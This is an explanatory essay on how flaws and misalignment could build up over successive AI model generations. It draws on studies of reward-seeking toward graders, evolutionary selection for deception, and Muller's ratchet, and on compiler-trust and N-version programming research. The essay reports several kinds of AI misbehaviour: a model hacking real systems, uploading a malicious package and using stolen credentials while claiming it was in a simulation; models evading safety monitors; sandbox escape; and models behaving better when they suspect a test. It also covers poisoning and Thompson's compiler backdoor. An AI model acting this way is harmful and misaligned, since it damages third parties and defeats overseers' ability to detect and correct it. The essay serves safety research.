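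Reinforcement learning may make a model more sensitive to graders even when nobody intends to train a model that cheats. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, developed a way to measure this sensitivity (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described graders as rewarding a certain programming style and users as preferring the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the first copy then uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the model has a gap of 50 percentage points in favour of the grader.

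The researchers applied this method to successive model versions from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. In one, the average gap was 86 points, up from 33 in the model it started from. The gap changed much less in the other, but that model had also learned to hack less thoroughly.

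### Selection over many generations

These experiments each follow the training of one model. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models what would happen over many generations if AI systems designed their successors and people chose which systems got computing power. In the model, each program has a fixed probability of producing each possible descendant. People allocate computing power according to a program's *fitness*, which could be a benchmark score or a person's judgment. A descendant may be very different from its parent, and the process never returns to an earlier program, so the possibilities form an endlessly branching tree.

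Fitness can fall in this model because a program can design worse successors, which can design even worse ones. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. These locked copies keep the population from losing its best programs, much as a company can keep an old model's weights in case the new one is worse.

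Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of real usefulness and success at deceiving evaluators. For example, if usefulness can contribute at most 10 points and deception at most 2, and programs can get close to both limits at once, average fitness approaches 12. This requires both parts to approach their maximum, so the population becomes as useful and as deceptive as possible.

This conclusion would change if deception reduced a program's usefulness enough. A program with 9 points for usefulness and 2 for deception would displace an honest program with 10 points, but a program with 7 and 2 would not. Selection can also be slow. If the 11-point program starts as 1% of the population, the honest program makes up the rest, and each only copies itself, the deceptive program will need 49 generations to reach a majority.

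Harris suggests that objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, could remove the advantage of deceiving people, but adds that they would not stop reward hacking. The hacking experiments suggest that they might not fully prevent deception either, because a habit of cheating automatic tests can spread to other behaviour. For example, the misaligned model at Anthropic repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task.

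The model leaves out many features of AI development. Its programs do not communicate or reuse parts of one another's code, though either could give flaws other ways to spread. It also leaves out the most obvious remedy, which is for people to change the fitness measure when they notice a problem. The result therefore shows how deception could come to dominate, but is not a prediction that it will.

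### Flaws that distort the measurement

Anthropic's accidental exposure of models' reasoning to its reward software belongs to this group because it may have taught the models to leave out evidence that monitors need. A different example is the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

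Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", because the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

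The same reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's chain of thought after the event and looks for sabotage and severe recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that no real system was at risk. The biased reasoning would therefore have hidden a second flaw from this monitor, the model's willingness to do harm to complete its task. Anthropic also tested safeguards that block dangerous actions as they happen, and these did catch the behaviour.

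Fixing a measurement can make a model look worse. If a company corrects a monitor that had been misled by biased reasoning, the monitor may report more problems even though the model has not changed. Developers who judge progress by the number of alarms could wrongly conclude that the model got worse, or might even prefer the broken monitor.

### Do newer models misbehave less?

There is good evidence that developers reduce many of the unwanted tendencies they know about. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, gave models short passages with missing phrases and five ways to fill each important gap. The choices revealed tendencies such as agreeing with authority figures, flattering people or treating weak and strong evidence as equal. Across four pairs of older and newer models, the newer model did better on 26 of 30 comparisons.

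| Older and newer model | Comparisons on which the newer model did better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

If newer models were no better or worse on average, chance would produce about 15 successes. Bosnjakovic calculates a probability of about 3 in 100,000 for a result this far from even, but he assumes the comparisons are independent. Several measure closely related kinds of flattery, so the evidence is weaker than this probability implies. He also ran each test only once per model and had not shown that the answers predict behaviour elsewhere.

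The improvement appeared only between major versions. In three comparisons between models of the same generation, the later release did better on 4 of 8, 4 of 8 and 4 of 6 measures. Developers may correct such tendencies mainly when they retrain a model extensively, but the study did not test the cause.

More serious misbehaviour has also declined in tests. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident with a task that could be solved only by attacking a system outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the lower rate is because it is unsure about the test's design. It also set tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox (an environment meant to confine it), and Mythos 5 was again the most prone of the tested models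 to leave.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning after examining models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series, but the behaviour had become less common across its released models. In an experiment, adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the behaviour, which may explain some of the improvement. As with the scaling mistake, developers seem able to reduce a flaw before they understand its cause.

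Developers can fix a flaw only after they notice it. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, though it now includes such tests. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of the records had missed it. A decline in a known problem is therefore evidence of how well developers fix the flaws they find, but it is little evidence of how many others remain undetected.

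### Why suspicion of tests matters

Newer models misbehave less in tests, but they have also become better at recognising alignment tests, as METR reported. Højmark and colleagues write that models are becoming more aware of their situation. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward, and that this can affect its behaviour.

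A model's suspicion that it is being tested could by itself produce a large apparent improvement. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of scenarios when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. An older version that never suspects a test would have a measured rate of 40%, while a newer version that suspects one in 90% of scenarios would have a rate of 4% (40% of the remaining 10%). Both would still behave identically in real use whenever they did not suspect a test. This case is extreme, but an evaluator could not rule it out from the two measured rates alone.

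Training against misbehaviour could cause such a change. Højmark and colleagues point out that it may teach a model what graders reward without changing how it behaves when no grader is present. In one of their tests, a model promised not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. The model's beliefs about what graders rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more in a version from late in training than in an early version. A model like this could do well on an honesty test because it had learned that graders reward honesty.

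A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and they might not have taken those actions on a real network. But Mythos 5 had said the same thing while attacking real systems, so such a statement is not enough to show that a model would behave safely outside a simulation.

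Developers could compare only the runs in which neither model voices suspicion. If misbehaviour had fallen in those runs too, suspicion would be a less likely explanation for the drop. However, models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour, so some of these runs could still involve unspoken suspicion. And if models voice suspicion in nearly every run, the few that remain may come from unusual scenarios and so be a poor guide to the rest.

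## What does the biology of accumulating mutations predict?

Natural selection works much like performance feedback. It removes mutations that clearly reduce the number of an organism's offspring, but often fails to remove those with weak effects. Biologists have studied what happens to these weaker mutations over hundreds or thousands of generations, far more than any experiment on AI models has covered.

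### Why a harmful mutation can spread

*Genetic drift* is random change in how common a mutation is. Some individuals leave more offspring than others through luck, so a mutation can vanish or spread to a whole population whatever its effect. Luck matters most in small populations. By a standard formula, a new mutation that lowers its carrier's number of offspring by 1% has about a 9% chance of spreading to everyone in a population of ten, compared with 10% for a mutation with no effect. In a population of 10,000, the harmful mutation has practically no chance of spreading to everyone.

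When an AI company trains a handful of candidate models and builds on one of them, the candidates resemble a very small population, so chance has a large effect on which minor flaws the next generation inherits.

### Muller's ratchet

In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller argued that drift does lasting damage to organisms that reproduce by copying themselves. Each offspring inherits all of its parent's mutations and may gain new ones. Mutations that exactly undo earlier ones are rare, so offspring almost never have fewer harmful mutations than their parent. Eventually, by chance, the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations all fail to reproduce. The lowest number of harmful mutations in the population then goes up by one, and it almost never comes back down. Biologists call this *Muller's ratchet*, after the tool that turns only one way.

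The individuals with the most mutations can also die out by chance. The textbook chapter *The Ratchet and the Red Queen* explains that the next-worst group soon produces replacements for them through new mutations. Without sexual reproduction, nothing comparable replaces the best group. Sexual reproduction can restore that group because it mixes the genes of two parents. If one parent has a faulty copy of one gene and the other has a faulty copy of a different gene, a child can inherit the sound copy of each.

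The ratchet turns quickly when the best group is small. The mathematician John Haigh worked out the expected size of that group in 1978, and *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* gives his result in this form:

n₀ = N × e^(−U/s)

Here n₀ is the number of individuals in the group with the fewest harmful mutations, and N is the population size. U is the average number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation, and s is the fraction by which each mutation lowers an individual's *fitness*, its success at surviving and reproducing.

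Each generation, mutation raises the average number of harmful mutations per individual by U, and selection lowers it by about s times the average, where s is the fraction by which each mutation reduces fitness. The average settles at U/s, where the two effects balance. If mutations occur independently, the share of individuals with none is e^(−U/s).

In a population of 10,000 where one individual in ten gets a new harmful mutation each generation, U is 0.1. If each mutation lowers fitness by 2%, the average individual has five mutations, and about 67 individuals have none. If each lowers fitness by only 1%, the average is ten and the expected number of individuals with none is 0.45, so the mutation-free group will soon disappear. The individuals with one mutation then become the fittest group, their number shrinks to the same level, and the process repeats.

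The average of U/s has the same form as u/d in the earlier model of an AI lineage, where each generation added u flaws and developers removed a fraction d. In that model, the total levelled off because developers could find and repair any flaw. Selection does not repair mutations. It only favours individuals that happen to have fewer of them, and it cannot restore those individuals once they are gone.

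### Which mutations do the most damage

The mildest mutations accumulate fastest, because selection hardly acts against them. But each one does the least harm, so mutations of intermediate severity are the most dangerous. Gabriel, Lynch and Bürger (1993), in *Muller's Ratchet and Mutational Meltdowns*, simulated asexual populations until they died out. The table shows their results for a population of eight in which one individual in a hundred gets a new mutation each generation.

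| Reduction in survival per mutation | Average generations until extinction |
|---|---|
| 46% | 20,804 |
| 28% | 2,598 |
| 10% | 1,295 |
| 1% | 5,609 |

Mutations that cut survival by 46% rarely spread, and those that cut it by 1% take a long time to add up. In populations of more than a few hundred, the most dangerous mutations usually lower survival by 10% or less.

A population's decline toward extinction can also accelerate. As mutations accumulate, fewer offspring survive and the population shrinks. Chance has more influence in a smaller population, so the next harmful mutation spreads more easily. Biologists call this a *mutational meltdown*. AI lineages could have a similar feedback if existing flaws, such as a broken test, make later ones harder to remove.

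They also found that imperfect repair can make a lineage die out sooner. A break in both strands of DNA usually kills the cell if nothing repairs it, which also removes the damage from the population. An imperfect repair saves the cell but may leave a mild mutation that its descendants inherit. In a simulation of two connected populations, a lineage in which every mutation was fatal often displaced one in which mutations were milder.

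Programmers can make the same bad trade. For example, a coding agent might stop a program from crashing by making it skip the files it can't read. This turns an obvious fault into a silent one, but a developer who counts only crashes would record it as an improvement.

Gabriel and colleagues also considered mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. They have their own DNA, which most animals inherit only from their mother. A mutation in this DNA can weaken the whole cell without slowing the copying of the mitochondrion that carries it, so selection among the mitochondria inside a cell can't remove it, however harmful it is. The researchers calculated that, with one such mutation per 100 to 1,000 copies, a single line of mitochondria would typically die out within a few hundred to several thousand cell generations. Whole species survive because cells and animals with fewer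 of these mutations do better than others.

Flaws that harm an AI model's users but don't affect the scores are in a similar position. Developers need another signal to remove them, such as complaints, incidents or lost customers, and those usually come after release.

### Eigen's error threshold

The ratchet depends on bad luck in a finite population, but in 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen described a limit that applies even in an infinite population. He considered self-copying molecules, each a sequence of L letters, with a chance μ of miscopying any given letter. The chance of a perfect copy is about e^(−μL), which falls quickly as the sequence gets longer.

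Suppose the best sequence makes σ times as many copies as the average of its competitors. It can hold its place only if its perfect copies alone outnumber what a competitor produces, so σ × e^(−μL) must be greater than 1. Rearranging this gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

L ≈ ln(σ) / μ

With one error per 10,000 letters and a best sequence that copies itself ten times as fast as the rest, the length limit is about 23,000 letters. If the best sequence copied itself a hundred times as fast as the rest, the limit would only double, to 46,000. Making the copying ten times as accurate would raise it to 230,000. Above the limit, the population becomes a changing mix of mutants and the best sequence is lost. *Why are viral genomes so fragile?* uses a closely related condition, under which a population of viruses can survive only if each virus's average number of offspring,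 multiplied by the chance that a copy has no harmful mutation, is above 1.

### Viruses passed through a bottleneck of one

In an experiment reported in 1990, the biologist Lin Chao created ideal conditions for the ratchet using Φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. Researchers spread the virus thinly over a layer of bacteria. Each virus kills the bacteria around it and leaves a clear spot full of its descendants. The researchers pick one spot at random, use it to infect a fresh layer, and repeat. Every transfer therefore reduces the population to a single virus, and selection can't do much because that virus is chosen at random.

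Chao followed 20 lineages this way and found that their fitness had fallen significantly. Helpful mutations, and mutations that reversed or compensated for earlier damage, were too rare to stop the decline. The bottlenecks caused the damage, not Eigen's limit. Φ6 makes at most about five errors per million letters, so even if the best sequence had only a twofold advantage, the limit would allow a genome of up to 139,000 letters, and the virus has about 13,400.

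In later experiments with Φ6, researchers sequenced the damaged viruses and found that some lineages had more mutations than observed drops in fitness, so some of the mutations had apparently done no measurable harm. A damaged virus could also recover. Researchers started new populations from one and reduced them to between 10 and 10,000 viruses at each transfer, and the populations that kept more viruses regained fitness faster. Two damaged viruses that infected the same cell could also exchange genome segments and produce healthier offspring.

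Extra mutations did less harm on average in viruses that were already in poor condition. Such results are a reason not to assume that accumulated flaws always make further flaws more harmful. *Evolution in constant environments* (Novella, 2016) makes the related point that fit virus populations lose fitness at bottlenecks wide enough for less fit populations to withstand.

### Bacteria and mice

RNA viruses such as Φ6 make unusually many copying errors, so Dan Andersson and Diarmaid Hughes repeated the test with *Salmonella*, a bacterium with a more typical error rate, in a study published in 1996. They repeatedly reduced 444 lineages to single cells. After about 1,700 generations, 1% of the lineages grew noticeably more slowly. Some had also lost the ability to make certain amino acids they needed to build proteins.

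The ratchet was real but slow, and it doesn't seem to be destroying the related bacterium *E. coli* in nature. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* (2026) points out that making amino acids takes 59 essential genes, any of which a mutation could disable, yet most natural strains can still make every amino acid. The exceptions include *Shigella*, close relatives that live in humans. Bacteria that have lost this ability usually live where they can get amino acids from their surroundings. An organism can safely lose a function it never has to use, much as a model can lose a skill that no test covers.

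A 20-year experiment on cloned mice is probably the best biological example of undetected damage. Teruhiko Wakayama and colleagues cloned a mouse, cloned the clone, and so on. According to Nature Asia's *Limitations of repeated cloning in mice* (2026), their earlier work had shown they could do this for up to 25 generations without affecting the animals' health. But *What happens when you clone mice for 20 years straight?* notes that the researchers hadn't checked for new mutations when they published that result in 2013, partly because sequencing whole genomes was still expensive.

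The Natural Historian's *When Genomes Fail* (2026) reports that the mice's birth rate declined steadily after the 27th generation. By the 57th, the mice had accumulated about 3,700 single-letter mutations that the original donor did not have, or roughly 65 per generation, and at least 16 large rearrangements. At some point the lineage had also lost an entire X chromosome. The mice still looked normal and lived about as long as usual, but every mouse in the 58th generation died.

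The measures the researchers tracked showed no sign of this for 25 generations. A series of AI models could also look healthy for a long time while flaws accumulate. But the mice are a single lineage, and the researchers could not remove the mutations as they found them.

### Testing the analogy on AI models

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) tested how well this theory carries over to AI, using simulations, small neural networks and language models. Giorgio Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, directed the study, and Claude models wrote the code and ran the experiments.

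The simplest simulation treats a model's knowledge as a list of 1,000 items, each with a probability. A child model learns by drawing n samples from its parent and adopting the frequencies it observes. This is the standard mathematical model of genetic drift. Variety, measured as the chance that two random samples are different items, shrinks on average by a fraction 1/n each generation. With 200 samples, half the variety is gone after about 139 generations.

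Real networks copied less faithfully than this, but they departed from drift in consistent ways. Networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never encountered, which slowed the loss of variety but also preserved some false items. A network that draws handwritten digits did the opposite and concentrated on the most common shapes. Adding one adjustable bias to the simulation reproduced each result.

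Gilestro then added real data to each generation. In biology, a few immigrants can keep a small population from losing its genetic variety. If m real samples enter per generation and they are a small minority of the training data, the lineage keeps about this share of the original variety:

2m / (2m + 1)

In the formula, the variety preserved depends on the number of real samples per generation, not their percentage of the training set. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the variety and ten preserve 95%, whether the model trains on 200 samples or two million. The trained networks fit this pattern less closely. The digit network needed about 10% real data to keep all 30 kinds of digit, and in one of the sequence networks the benefit kept growing as the real share rose.

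The 95% figure can also mislead, because this measure of variety depends mostly on common items. An item that makes up one sample in 10,000 has only a 0.1% chance of being among ten real samples. A developer would need 10,000 real samples in every generation to have even a 63% chance of including it. But when Gilestro used all the real data on one topic out of ten, the lineage kept about half of that topic's rare items, compared with 7% when he spread the data evenly.

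A developer who wants each new model to keep a rare safeguard, such as refusing an unusual dangerous request, should include examples of that request in every generation's data. More human text on other subjects won't help much.

The same rule might apply to how flaws get in. Gilestro cites research on deliberate tampering in which about 250 documents were enough to give models with 600 million to 13 billion weights a rare behaviour. The largest models were trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the effect. A developer therefore can't assume that a few hundred bad examples are harmless just because they are a tiny fraction of the data.

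### Can merging models undo the damage?

The closest thing to sexual reproduction in AI is *merging*, in which developers combine trained models, often by averaging their weights. Gilestro trained three specialists from the same small language model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. The merged model scored 65% across all three tasks, compared with 59% for the best specialist. In another experiment, two image classifiers had each forgotten the categories the other knew. Each scored about 50% alone, and the merged model scored 95.5%. Merging can therefore restore an ability that one line has lost but another still has.

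Averaging also weakens any trait that only one parent has. On harder puzzles, the merged model scored 41%, no better than the best specialist. The separate specialists scored 50% when each question was sent to the right one.

Repeated merging was worse. Gilestro started three lineages from one language model. In every generation, each lineage learned a new skill and got some practice on its old ones. He ran the experiment three times under several merging rules. The table shows the final accuracy across all six skills.

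| Rule for merging | Accuracy after six generations |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 79% |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 27% |

The trouble came partly from incompatible habits the lineages had learned, such as answering a two-way question with "yes" or "no" in one task and with "1" or "2" in another. These habits don't explain the timing, since the collapse came at about the same point whether Gilestro moved the conflicting tasks earlier or later. Merging with an ancestor avoided the collapse, as he says, but it still did much worse than not merging at all.

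None of these experiments tested whether merging removes a harmful trait. Averaging would probably weaken a flaw that only one parent has, just as it weakens a skill, but it can't remove a flaw that all the parents share. Likewise, in biology, recombination can reverse the ratchet only while some individuals still lack the mutation, and even then it may be too weak. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* simulated a billion gut bacteria with a generous rate of gene exchange, and fitness still declined when very mild mutations were frequent enough.

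Gilestro's study reproduces the irreversible part of Muller's ratchet, since a simulated lineage that adopted its own impoverished output as its new standard never recovered what it had lost. But the simulation includes nothing equivalent to new harmful mutations, so it is good evidence about how models lose rare abilities and much weaker evidence about how they gain new flaws.

### Is there an error threshold for AI?

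Eigen's limit suggests a conjecture about AI systems that improve themselves. If a system generates its own training data and judges the results, each generation introduces errors that its judgment may not catch. Above some level of complexity, errors might arrive faster than the system could correct them, and the lineage would deteriorate however capable it was at the start. Lineages that get enough outside correction, for example from mathematical proofs or the rules of a game, could keep improving.

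Eigen's formula can't give that level because its terms have no clear equivalents in AI. A computer copies a model's weights exactly, so nothing corresponds to the fixed chance of error in copying each letter. Many different settings of the weights can do the same job, so there is also no single best sequence to lose.

Gilestro's results don't show a threshold at which a safe lineage suddenly begins to collapse either. Variety declined smoothly as the amount of real data fell. But this is weak evidence against the conjecture, because his simulation measured lost variety, not the copying errors that Eigen's limit describes.

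The earlier model of new flaws and repairs fits this question better. In that model, if developers keep removing the same fraction of flaws, a pipeline that gains ten times as many per generation ends up with ten times the total. That could be very bad, but the increase is proportional and has no threshold. An AI lineage could still have a tipping point, but it would depend more on the rates of repair and knock-on damage than on size alone.

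The part of the conjecture about outside correction is more plausible. In another of Gilestro's simulations, 60 agents evolved for 80 generations and converged on a confident wrong answer when he scored them only on how well they agreed with one another. He acknowledges that this was bound to happen, because a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. The result still illustrates the risk of having related models judge one another's work with no independent check.

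### Where the comparison breaks down

Mutations are random, but people and AI systems usually change a training pipeline to improve it, and they test many of the changes. A typical change should therefore be much less harmful than a typical mutation. However, mistakes by the same coding model may be correlated, while mutations in different individuals are mostly independent. If the model misuses a library, it can repeat the error in a hundred files, including the tests that should have caught it.

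AI lineages have also existed for far fewer generations. No commercial series of models has reached 57, let alone the 1,700 of the *Salmonella* experiment. But the number of flaws added per generation matters as much to the ratchet as the number of generations, and each new AI model comes with thousands of changes to code, data and settings. In one simulation by Gabriel and colleagues, a population of 512 lasted about 1,300 generations with an average of one new mutation per individual every two generations, so about 650 new mutations arose along a typical line of descent. A company whose pipeline gains ten flaws per generation would reach that number in 65 generations, and one that gains 100 would reach it in seven. Nobody has measured how many flaws AI pipelines gain per generation.

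Another difference is that an AI lineage doesn't have to die out when it deteriorates. If a new model is visibly worse, the company can keep using the old one.

The most important difference from biology is that developers can inspect and edit what they inherit. Muller's ratchet turns only one way because reverse mutations are rare, but a programmer who finds a faulty line of code can quickly change it back. Developers can correct only the flaws they find, however, and flaws in a model's weights are harder to correct than those in code or data.

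Developers can also return to an old version of a model or its code, much as biologists can freeze viruses and bacteria and revive them years later. In both cases, going back loses the improvements made since. It also requires a version from before the flaw appeared and a reason to suspect that something is wrong. Wakayama's team had no such reason at the 25th generation, when the clones still looked healthy.

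## Do independent lineages and rebuilding from scratch expose inherited flaws?

The cloned mice carried hidden damage for years partly because nobody had a reason to look for it. If developers build the same thing a second way, without reusing parts of the first version, any unexpected difference between the results gives them a reason to look and a place to start. Programmers have used this approach for decades on compilers, which can pass their own flaws to their successors.

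### A flaw that no source code shows

A compiler is a program that turns source code into machine code. Programmers write the compiler for the C language in C, so they need the previous version to build the next one. Ken Thompson, who helped create the operating system Unix, described a consequence of this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

He began with a harmless example. In C, the symbol \v stands for the vertical tab character, which has the number 11. To add \v to the compiler, a programmer writes the number 11 in the compiler's source code and builds a new compiler. The new compiler translates \v to 11, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v. Each compiler then passes the number on to the next, although it no longer appears in the source. If the programmer had typed 12 by mistake, every later compiler would have produced the wrong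 character from source code that looked correct.

Thompson then did something similar on purpose. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a secret password. A second piece of code recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the new compiler. Once he had built this compiler, he could delete both pieces from the source, and every later compiler would still contain them. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that Thompson tried this on a real system and its users never noticed. They examined the machine code, but the compiler had also altered the tool they used to read it.

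A model that learns from an earlier model's output can inherit a flaw in much the same way. The student models that acquired a preference for owls from lists of numbers had clean training code and data that looked clean. The preference came from the model that generated the lists.

### Building a compiler twice

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's attack, which he calls *diverse double-compiling*. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proved that it works under stated assumptions. In the simplest case, someone has a compiler, A, that should be the result of compiling its own source code with itself. The test has three steps:

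1. Compile A's source code with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, B, has different machine code from A because T translates differently, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B, to produce C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is clean, C will be identical to it, because A and B follow the same instructions for translating a program. If A contains Thompson's hidden code, C will differ from A, because neither the source code nor T contains anything that would add it. The test would also reveal the mistaken 12, as long as T had the right number.

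Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that someone had deliberately corrupted. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains that T can be slow or even malicious, as long as its malicious code doesn't affect the test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, without knowing which one the tester would choose as T. A compiler that passes can still have bugs. The test shows only that its source code accurately describes what it does, so people can look for the bugs there.

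Other programmers have tried to avoid relying on an old compiler. In 2023, the developers of GNU Guix, a system for installing software, reported that they could build its collection of programs starting from a 357-byte program, which a person can check by hand. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on until the chain reaches a modern C compiler. The developers still needed an existing operating system and a larger helper program to run the steps.

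### Why the exact test doesn't work for models

Wheeler's test requires the compiler that produced A to be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. A company can make a training run repeat exactly by fixing the random seeds and the order of the calculations, but only if it uses the same software, with the same bugs. Independently written software would add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the two runs would end with different weights even if both programs were correct.

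A second difficulty arises when an older model helps to write the training data. A compiler's source code determines exactly how the compiler should translate a program, so B can stand in for A. But no document specifies exactly what a model should write when a developer asks for 10,000 helpful answers. If a different company's model writes them, the new model will learn from different text, and most of the resulting differences won't be flaws.

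Developers therefore have to compare how the models behave. This is a much weaker test, because two models that give the same answers to 10,000 questions can still differ on the next one, whereas identical compilers always produce the same output from the same input.

Exact comparisons are still possible for some parts of the pipeline. To check the script that was supposed to delete duplicate documents but compared only their first lines, a second programmer could write another script from the same description, run both on the same text and look at every document that only one of them deleted. Thousands of missing court rulings would be hard to overlook. The same check would work for programs that compute grades or split text into tokens, but only if the second programmer doesn't make the same mistake as the first.

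### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and outputs the most common answer. The method relies on different programmers making different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about 0.03% of inputs.

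In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the specification for a simple missile-defence program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were not allowed to discuss the project. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a reference program they trusted.

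Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the mistakes appeared in more than one program. For example, the students had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. Some calculated the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, and more than one student forgot to check for both values. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The shared failures involved students from both universities, so they did not simply come from one teacher or class.

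Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, the mistakes that remain in well-tested software are the ones a second team is most likely to repeat. Independent versions would then be less useful for finding flaws that testing missed than for finding mistakes in general.

### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically that separate programmers could be expected to fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version of a program fails on input x. Two versions written separately fail independently on that particular input, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives:

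P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what people would expect if failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies across inputs and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them, and half of all versions fail on each of the other 1%. The average failure rate is then 0.5%. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 40,000. But they fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is one input in 400 overall. The second version therefore exposes only half of the first version's failures, even though the programmers worked separately.

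Adding versions to a majority vote can make it wrong more often on the hardest inputs. If 60% of versions give the same wrong answer to a question, a randomly chosen version is wrong 60% of the time, a vote among three is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among nine 73%.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) explains a later extension of this model, in which the teams use different methods. The extension replaces the variance with the covariance between an input's difficulty for one method and its difficulty for the other. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A second AI lineage would therefore be most useful if its developers used different methods from the first lineage's developers,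 rather than just being different people.

Popov and Littlewood also warn that some kinds of testing reduce diversity. If two teams compare their programs and fix every disagreement, only the mistakes that both programs share remain, and further comparison won't reveal them.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies also share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

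| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. On the Hugging Face questions, each similarity raised agreement by about seven percentage points. That is small compared with the gap between 42% and 13%, so most of the agreement can't be due to a shared company or architecture. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

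Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Their similarity measure corrects for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors were independent. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The trend held within individual subjects, and question difficulty explained little of it.

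Shared mistakes also affect grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy.

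Kim and colleagues describe a related problem in which a judge that relies on its own knowledge marks a correct answer as wrong because it has the answer wrong itself. If an older model grades its successor this way, it will penalise the successor for correcting one of the older model's own mistakes, which could help the flaw survive from one generation to the next.

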